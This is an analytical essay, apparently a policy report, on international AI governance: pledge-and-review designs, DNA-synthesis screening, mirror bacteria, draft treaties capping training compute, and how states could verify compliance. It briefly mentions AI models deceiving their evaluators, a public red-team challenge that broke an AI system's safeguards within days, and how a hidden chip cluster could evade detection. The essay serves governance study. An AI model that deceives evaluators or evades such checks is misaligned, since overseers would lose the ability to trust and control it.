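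Delays within each cycle matter too. Paris pledges are due nine to twelve months before the conference that considers them. On METR's trend, AI time horizons would grow six- to tenfold in that time. Countries had to submit their reports for the 2026 nuclear safety review by 1 September 2025, according to the summary report of the Convention on Nuclear Safety (2026).

Proposals for AI treaties usually include faster updates. Many would regulate models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, and any such threshold becomes outdated as algorithms improve. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes one draft treaty under which states would review the threshold at least once a year. It also cites researchers who would revise the threshold as often as every couple of months.

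### Which designs have people proposed?

*International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) reviews 49 proposals for new international bodies on AI. Some newer proposals borrow directly from the Paris Agreement. *Towards a Global AI Governance Framework Through Lessons From the Paris Agreement* (2026) recommends combining voluntary commitments with peer accountability and shared goals. Countries would phase the agreement in, with separate arrangements for different uses of AI, and developing countries would receive technical help.

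In *AI needs its own Paris Agreement*, Palacio (2026) calls for a stricter agreement than Paris. It would combine evolving commitments and regular reviews with common definitions, mandatory incident reports, protection of model weights and independent testing of the riskiest systems. Political bodies could impose consequences on those who ignored their commitments. Much of this is closer to arms control than to pledge-and-review.

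The World Internet Conference, an organisation based in Beijing, has proposed several kinds of review. Its *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) cites the World Trade Organization's Trade Policy Review, in which members examine one another's policies, as a model for checking whether states carry out their AI commitments. It also suggests urgent warnings like those that states must give after a nuclear accident. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), also from the Conference, proposes retesting after companies fix problems, and a common format for incident reports. Contributors include staff of Alibaba and Tencent, and one of the two leaders works at Cambridge. The reports don't represent the Chinese government's position, but they show that peer review has some support among Chinese AI experts.

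A simpler proposal would build on the AI summits, which the host country currently staffs. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests a permanent secretariat that could continue work between summits and check whether companies are keeping their safety commitments. That would fill the most obvious gap in the Seoul commitments.

### How could an AI agreement work in practice?

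An agreement could combine these ideas by setting a common minimum on four subjects and letting each state pledge to do more.

| Subject | Common minimum | Evidence for reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Outside experts test frontier models for dangerous abilities before release | Methods, results and what the tests could not rule out |
| Security | Companies protect model weights against theft to an agreed standard | Results of staged break-ins |
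| Incidents | The state warns other members of a serious incident within 24 hours | A log in a common format, including near misses |
| Capability thresholds | Agreed safeguards, a review or a halt begins at a stated level of ability | Scores on shared tests |

Governments would make the pledges, since only they can require companies to comply, and national testing bodies would collect the evidence. The United States already has one, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the center has testing agreements with Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. Many countries would need help to take part. Fewer than 30% of the 24 countries that the World Internet Conference assessed had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

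Experts from other members would then examine each state's report. This could work as it does under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which puts countries with large and small nuclear programmes in the same review group. France received more than 240 questions from other members in the 2026 review, according to ASNR's *10th Review Meeting of the IAEA Convention on Nuclear Safety*. Reviewers of AI pledges should also be able to find that a pledge is too weak, which the Paris Agreement's experts are not allowed to do.

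Secrecy is a harder problem because evidence about safety can also help a competitor. METR's 2026 review of Anthropic shows one way to handle it. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the reviewers spent 11 weeks examining data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed staff. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times.

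Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from METR's published report. The report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), explains that METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether the findings depended on it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Readers therefore know the conclusion and how much of its basis is missing, but they still have to trust METR.

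States could use the same rule. Evaluators whom the home state accepts would see the raw evidence, while other members would see the methods, the conclusions and a list of what was missing. However, a state's own evaluators might protect its companies. Members could reduce this risk by having every national body test the same publicly available model and comparing the results. They could also directly test any model whose weights a company had released for download. For this to work, members would have to share their test methods, at least confidentially. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the US government has kept its own framework for evaluating models out of public view.

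China and the United States would both need new rules to allow continuous review. The analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express that Chinese regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, but only for companies that offer a service to the public. Outside evaluators have no right to stay in a Chinese laboratory while it develops a model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed such evaluators for American companies, but US law doesn't require them.

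Members could schedule reviews by capabilities as well as by date, meeting whenever the best time horizon had quadrupled since the last review, and at least once a year. At the current pace they would meet about every seven months. A serious incident, a crossed threshold or a decision to weaken a pledge would also trigger an early review.

Pledges could also depend on one another. Suppose three states each pledge to require a certain number of weeks of outside testing before a company releases a frontier model.

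| State | Alone | If the others match it |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 weeks | 8 weeks |
| B | 1 week | 6 weeks |
| C | 4 weeks | 12 weeks |

If the agreement applies the lowest matching offer to everyone, all three require at least six weeks. B also knows that if it raises its offer to eight weeks, the other two will have to do the same. Uniform commitments of this kind did best in Schmidt and Ockenfels' experiment. If one state broke its promise, the others could go back to the shorter times they had offered alone.

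### Would such an agreement reduce the risk?

Pledge-and-review could start quickly, because governments could first pledge measures already under way. Six American companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, 2026). They have since agreed to hire external auditors by the end of December and aim to have board committees review their compliance by the end of January 2027 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). The United States could include those plans in its first pledge.

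States that distrust each other can also report incidents. In The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University says of the proposed US–China warning system that the two governments need only recognise that they share some vulnerabilities. The article also reports that US officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Regular reports and exercises would give officials practice using the channel before a crisis.

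Reviewers could also help develop common measurements. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed comparing models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Zvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, supports publishing perplexity scores but points out that they cover only the first stage of training and depend on how each company divides up and selects its text. OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores, although they were released almost three years apart. Perplexity alone would not have shown most of the progress between them, so treaty members would need several measures and a way to replace those that stopped working.

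Better information does not remove the incentive to race. In the two-state example at the start, each state gains 1 per round while both cooperate. Suppose a cheating state gains 2 once and then nothing, because cooperation ends. If p is the chance that another round will matter, cooperation is worth 1/(1 − p), which exceeds 2 only if p is above ½.

Now suppose both states think there is a 40% chance that the AI race will still be undecided in a year. With yearly rounds, cooperation is worth only 1.7, so both cheat. With quarterly rounds, the same belief implies about an 80% chance that each round will be followed by another, and cooperation is worth 4.9. Frequent reviews can therefore make cooperation possible where yearly reviews would fail. But this works only if reviewers can detect cheating within the quarter and if a few months' head start is not enough to win the race.

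Safety measures may also look like attempts to hold back a rival. Amodei has called for slower development but also for blocking chip sales to China. Zhao, quoted in The Indian Express, thinks Beijing will probably judge such proposals by their effect on competition as well as safety. Pledges on incident reports and security are easier to separate from that competition than pledges to delay a model.

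Governments might make weak pledges, as many did under the Paris Agreement. A common minimum would limit this, although the countries with the most advanced companies would have the most influence over how strict it was. States could more easily agree on a strict minimum if they set rules for abilities that no model has yet reached, because they would not yet know whose company will reach them first. Yet when evidence about its thresholds became unclear, Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause, and a government might do the same.

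There may not be time for repeated reviews to strengthen countries' pledges. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi thinks superintelligence could arrive in 2027 and warns against any plan that assumes more time than that. He also rejects plans that fail if progress is slower. Fast reviews and thresholds agreed in advance would help if progress were rapid, but stopping a dangerous project would require mandatory limits and inspections.

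A favourable review could also make people feel safer than they are. Scholefield and colleagues explain that test scores can change significantly with the wording of the questions, and that no list of tests can cover every way a model might cause harm. They quote the UK's AI Security Institute acknowledging that its evaluations can't certify a system as safe. Chinese guidance now lists models deceiving their evaluators as a risk. Reviewers could refuse to label any model "safe" and publish what they were unable to test, but politicians and companies might still present a completed review as proof of safety.

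Some critics will fear that a voluntary agreement would delay a stronger one. The precedents are mixed. The Vienna Convention of 1985 required no cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals, but states agreed to binding cuts in the Montreal Protocol two years later. The climate convention of 1992 also began without binding cuts, and the world still has no effective limit on emissions. For AI, the case for starting with pledges is strongest where the pledges produce evidence that a binding agreement would need anyway.

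### Can pledges keep dangerous DNA from the wrong people?

Biologists can order custom-made DNA online. In gene-synthesis screening, the supplier compares each order with the genetic sequences of dangerous germs and toxins and checks who the customer is. If an order matches, an expert decides whether the customer has a good reason for it. The supplier can then ask for more information, refuse the order or alert the authorities.

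Leading suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and promised to screen both orders and customers. Its members have said they account for about 80% of the market. But screening costs money and can drive customers away, so other suppliers have a reason to free ride.

Even suppliers that screen can miss dangerous orders. In 2023, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with the FBI's approval, ordered disguised pieces of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent the DNA. Some suppliers may have judged the customer legitimate. In 2025, a team led by Microsoft reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign toxins so that screening software missed many of them. After updates, the software caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work.

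These tests suggest a useful way to review pledges. Each government could pledge that all suppliers in its territory will screen to a common standard, and reviewers could check by placing test orders, without entering a laboratory or seeing a company's secrets. Reviewers could also update the standard as new ways of avoiding detection appear.

Nationally determined standards would suit this problem badly because a malicious buyer would buy from the country with the weakest rules. States could instead form a kind of club by funding only scientists who buy DNA from suppliers that screen orders. The United States adopted such a rule in 2024. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, but they missed the deadline. Members could also restrict the equipment that non-screening suppliers can buy, much as the Montreal Protocol restricted trade with non-members.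 The rules would also have to cover benchtop synthesisers, which let laboratories make DNA without ordering it.

### Could scientists agree not to make mirror bacteria?

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth builds its proteins and DNA from only one form of each. Mirror bacteria would use the opposite forms. Nobody has made any, but 38 scientists, including two Nobel laureates, warned in *Science* in December 2024 that mirror bacteria could be extraordinarily dangerous. Immune systems might fail to recognise them, and the viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect them. They might spread through the environment and kill people, animals and plants.

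The scientists asked researchers not to create mirror bacteria, and funders not to pay for such work, unless strong evidence showed that it would be safe. Some of them had earlier hoped to make mirror cells themselves. The main doubt about the danger is whether the bacteria would find enough food, because many nutrients would have the wrong form for them. The scientists replied that some common nutrients have no mirror form, so the bacteria could use them. Researchers cannot safely release the bacteria to test whether they would find enough food.

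Restraint should be easier with mirror bacteria than with AI. The scientists thought the bacteria were at least a decade away and would take great effort to make. A state would gain little from making them, and they would be a poor weapon because they could also kill its own people. If governments accept the danger, they mainly need to coordinate and agree on where the forbidden work begins.

Scientists still disagree about where to draw the line on mirror-biology research. Mirror-image molecules can make good medicines because the body breaks them down slowly, and they can't reproduce by themselves. Ting Zhu, a biochemist in China who makes mirror-image enzymes, has argued that mirror organisms are a distant prospect and that broad restrictions would hold back useful research. A common pledge could therefore ban work aimed at a living mirror cell while allowing research on mirror molecules.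 Funders could report relevant grants each year, and reviewers could meet early if a laboratory made a key component, such as a mirror version of the machinery cells use to build proteins.

A pledge would not stop someone who wanted to cause a catastrophe, but that person would first need tools and knowledge that don't yet exist, and scientists who keep the pledge would not develop them. Other advances in biology may still make mirror bacteria easier to create, so governments would need stronger controls in place before a small group could make them in secret.

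## What would a binding, verified agreement on AI require?

To stop a dangerous AI project, the members of a binding agreement would have to decide what to forbid, how to detect cheating, how to respond to it, and when to lift the limits.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote a full draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, and think AI companies are not on course to make superintelligence safe. Their draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before it is trained, so the draft limits the amount of computing used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a chip performs.

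| Computing used in training | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | US and Chinese inspectors must approve in writing, and developers may use only listed methods |
| More than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Banned |

These limits are low enough that the draft would have banned DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Companies could keep running the models they already had. The draft also bans research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as the design of faster AI chips.

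The conditional treaty proposed by Scholefield and colleagues would let companies continue AI development above a compute threshold unless auditors found the risk unacceptable. Government AI safety institutes would set the threshold, which earlier proposals put between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ FLOP. The institutes would test models during training, with access to their inner workings, while accredited private firms would audit security and risk management. If an institute found an unacceptable risk, the state would have to make the company pause.

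The conditional treaty is less clear about what happens when test results are ambiguous, as Anthropic's were in early 2026. The institutes are supposed to be convinced that a model is safe enough, but the duty to pause begins only when they decide that it isn't. A treaty would need to state who bears the burden of proof.

### How would other countries check?

Checks under the draft ban would begin with declarations. Within 120 days, each state would register every chip cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. It would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any of the chips.

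Other members could compare the register with sales records. New chips are fairly easy to follow, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors and only the Dutch company ASML makes a machine needed to produce them. Older chips are harder to trace, and Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100 chips into China.

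Large data centres are also visible from outside. An H100 chip uses about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts even before cooling. Satellites can spot the buildings, power lines and heat, but they can't show what the chips are doing.

Inspectors would have to work inside data centres and be able to tell whether chips are training a new model or running an existing one. With the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than running does, so an operator could install cables that are too slow for training. Inspectors could also compare power use with the operator's logs, then rerun some of the logged work and check that the results match. If they still couldn't be sure, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

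| Tool | What it can show | Status in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, customs and financial records | Who bought chips | Available, but misses smuggling |
| Satellites and power monitoring | Where large data centres are | Available |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Hidden sites and forbidden research | Available, but informants need stronger protection |
| Inspectors, cameras and seals | Whether declared chips are in place | Routine in nuclear plants, but new to AI |
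| Slow cables and rerun workloads | Whether chips are training a model | Proposed, with the details still to be worked out |
| Secure monitoring built into chips | Location and use, checked remotely | Research |

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that chip-based monitoring secure enough to resist a capable state would take two to five years to develop. Less secure versions might take months. Current chips could receive tracking software through an update, but an owner who wanted to hide something could refuse the update.

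### What could a cheat still do?

A smaller cluster is easier to hide but takes longer to train a model. The times below assume the chips run at half their maximum speed.

| H100s in the cluster | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Could other states find it? |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Yes |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Probably |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 4 months | With difficulty |
| 16 | 2 years | With great difficulty |

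A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips, worth about $31 million at 2025 prices, could therefore break the limit in under two weeks. That alone shouldn't cause a catastrophe, because Scher and colleagues set the limit below the level at which they expect danger from 2025 methods. The same cluster would need more than three years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the limit. A cluster of 10,000 chips could reach it in four months, but other states would probably notice a cluster of that size.

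Better algorithms would erode this margin. Scher and colleagues cite research showing that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a cheat could do with 10²⁴ FLOP what takes 10²⁶ today. If algorithms improved twice as fast, that would take about two years. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut computing needs about sevenfold.

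The draft therefore restricts research as well as chips. Leading AI companies employed roughly 5,000 technical staff in 2025, of whom perhaps a few hundred were crucial, so inspectors could interview many of them and track where they worked. But inspectors might miss a small team developing a different kind of AI on ordinary computers.

Existing models are a bigger gap, because it is much harder to check that nobody is using an old model for forbidden research than that nobody is training a new one. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought this mattered little, because existing models did not seem able to advance AI much by themselves. That judgement looks weaker now. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost of news and reactions, Anthropic's model Claude writes more than 80% of the code merged into the company's systems. An agreement negotiated now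 would need checks on how companies use the models they already have, and Scher and colleagues warned that such checks might become impossible as models improved.

### Who would decide that a state had cheated?

Under the draft ban, a state accused of cheating would have five days to explain itself. Any member could request a challenge inspection, and the accused state would have to grant access within 24 hours of the request being approved. But an executive council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would have to approve the request by consensus. The council would also need consensus to decide whether a state had broken the agreement.

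Read literally, this lets each of the two most important members veto an inspection of its own territory or a finding against itself. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless a large majority of the council votes to stop it.

If the council found a breach, it could order extra monitoring, make the state give up chips or call for sanctions. The draft also allows a member state with credible evidence to act without the council by taking "protective actions", including cyberattacks and military strikes on data centres, as a last resort. That state would have to publish its reasons and stop once the danger had passed. Other members would promise not to treat the action as aggression, and the council would review it afterwards.

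The threat of bombing a data centre might deter a small country, but it is much less believable between two nuclear powers. A government whose data centre had just been bombed might retaliate despite having promised not to. The attacker could also be wrong, as the United States and its allies were about Iraq's weapons in 2003.

Scher and colleagues mention a technical alternative in which the United States and China install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's large clusters. This would make enforcement quicker and less violent, but each government could also use its switch as a weapon in unrelated disputes, and hackers could target the system. Scholefield and colleagues prefer trade incentives. They describe a proposal for states that meet common AI standards to restrict trade in AI products with states that don't, much as Nordhaus's climate club would tax outsiders'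 exports.

### When should the limits end?

Governments may refuse limits on a valuable technology if they can't see how those limits would end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked for precedents in arms and environmental treaties, including the Paris Agreement, and found none that set conditions for ending the treaty once it had achieved its purpose. Their exit terms mainly covered what happens when a state wants to leave early.

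Finke then graded possible conditions for relaxing a limit on computing. A condition is accurate if it is met only when AI development has become safe enough to continue.

| Condition for relaxing the limit | Accurate? | Easy to verify? | Leaves states free to decide? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium |
| A joint global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low |
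| Enough progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium |

The conditions for lifting limits that are easiest to verify are also less accurate guides to whether the limits are still needed. A period without incidents, for example, may show only that the limits are working, and someone who wanted to keep the limits could deliberately cause an incident.

Even a precise test of progress can mislead. Finke describes one in which people spent a total of 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful answers. None of them succeeded on all ten test cases, but when the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did within five days.

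Finke therefore recommends limits that last five years, during which a new organisation would draft the conditions for relaxing them. The conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and social upheaval. If the members couldn't agree on them, they could extend the limits by two years or let them end. A government that wanted to resume the race would only have to reject every proposal and refuse an extension. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the limits would instead stay in place by default, since the agreement has no end date and either the United States or China could block any relaxation.

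The proposals also differ on withdrawal. Finke would require four months' notice, because a country outside the agreement could build a frontier data centre in about that time and members might need to respond. Scher and colleagues would require 12 months' notice and would make a departing state destroy its large chip clusters or hand them over. The state would still face protective actions if it tried to build superintelligence. These terms leave a state little to gain by withdrawing openly, but they may discourage states from joining.

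### Could countries start with national laws?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlines a law for the United States that is less strict than either treaty. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s Not Enough* (2026) lists its main elements:

- companies assess the risks before they train an advanced model or use it internally
- independent experts test models, and the government can block those it considers unsafe
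- outside evaluators work within companies, with "employee-like access"
- companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor
- companies must meet safety thresholds before they advance their models further

The waiting period is meant to stop AI from speeding up its own development so much that people can't study each new model in time. A qualified agency could extend it. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version, which exempts safety work, and has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

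*Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the software blog Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic can confirm the delay, because only the company knew the original date. Anthropic also decides for itself which work counts as safety research. Evaluators inside the company could check both the delay and the classification.

An international agreement could coordinate such laws. Each country would pass the same minimum rules and have its own evaluators work in its laboratories, and governments would exchange the evaluators' findings. The waiting period shows most clearly why this is needed. Finke estimates that the United States leads China by about seven months. If each waiting period delayed the next generation of models by its full length and Chinese companies did not wait, the United States would lose its lead by the third or fourth generation.

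The waiting period would be one of the hardest rules to verify across borders. China would have to be confident that American companies weren't using finished models for research, and the United States would need the same confidence about Chinese companies. Reports from resident evaluators would help only if each government trusted the other's evaluators. Compliance with a decision to block a large training run would be easier to check, because the data centre would have to stop training.

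Some critics think the outline is too weak. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, wants to ban AI that people can't control rather than slow its development. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate, but notes that Amodei presents the outline as a minimum. Amodei opposes a full pause because he thinks it is infeasible and could let authoritarian states build advanced AI first.

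### Would binding limits do more harm than good?

Axios reported in December 2026 that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape regulation to suit themselves. The technology founder Brivael Le Pogam, quoted by Freedom Bunker, argues that leading laboratories can afford enough lawyers to write the rules and shut out competitors. He adds that Amodei has no plan for controlling the officials who would control AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei acknowledges that his support for regulation has drawn such accusations before.

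Rules that apply only to the most advanced models would spare most small companies, at least until they caught up. The draft ban would restrain the leaders much more, and the people who drafted it have no model to sell. But it could still protect established companies, because they could keep selling access to models already trained above the limit, while newcomers could not train one.

The ban would also concentrate power in governments, which would control large chip clusters and track researchers. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse this power, but argue that without an agreement, a single company might build superintelligence, leaving perhaps one to ten people in charge of it. Safeguards such as narrow legal powers and public reporting would reduce the danger from governments. Even so, only two members would have a vote on the council, though every member would have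 to accept inspections.

The most serious drawback may be the loss of AI's benefits. Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If that is right, a halt lasting decades would allow a great many deaths that AI could have prevented. The draft allows specialised medical AI and the continued use of existing models, but these may achieve less than more capable general models would. Scher and colleagues think giving up these benefits is justified even if the chance of human extinction is only 10%. Someone who puts the risk far lower could reasonably disagree.

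Rivals will also worry about espionage. For medium-sized training runs, the draft gives inspectors access to all the code and data but bars them from taking storage devices out of the building. Military and intelligence data centres could have less intrusive checks. Governments would probably insist on this exception, but it would make those sites the obvious places to cheat.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call for institutional reform instead. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they argue that AI's effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on its capabilities, and they consider society's resilience the most neglected defence. Better computer security and preparation for outbreaks would help no matter who caused the danger, even a state outside any treaty, and would not require rivals to inspect each other.

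Scher and colleagues reply that some attacks, perhaps including those with biological weapons, may always be cheaper to carry out than to defend against. Even where defence would eventually win, attackers could get AI tools before hospitals or power companies had fixed their weaknesses. This is a good argument against relying on resilience alone, but it doesn't count against building defences now, especially since a treaty could take years to negotiate and might fail.

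### Can pledges grow into binding limits?

Scher and colleagues describe one possible path that begins much like pledge-and-review. The United States and China would first issue a joint declaration, publish limited information about chips and fund research on verification. They would then exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential AI systems and warn each other before major training runs. They would adopt binding limits and bring in other countries only after testing the checks.

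A framework convention could give this process a legal form. States first agree on broad aims and institutions, then add detailed rules in later protocols, as they did for the ozone layer and the climate. Scholefield and colleagues cite Villalobos and Maas's advice to list the planned protocols at the start, with dates for negotiating them. Finke would go further and set limits from the first day, because AI changes much faster than the ozone layer did.

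The first stage could also displace the later ones. Governments might present a weak agreement as proof that they had dealt with the problem, and companies would have an interest in keeping it weak. Meanwhile, chips would spread, states might build secret data centres, and each new generation of models would make it harder to check how people use AI.

Early pledges would speed up a treaty most if they produced trained inspectors, tested equipment and a register of large chip clusters.
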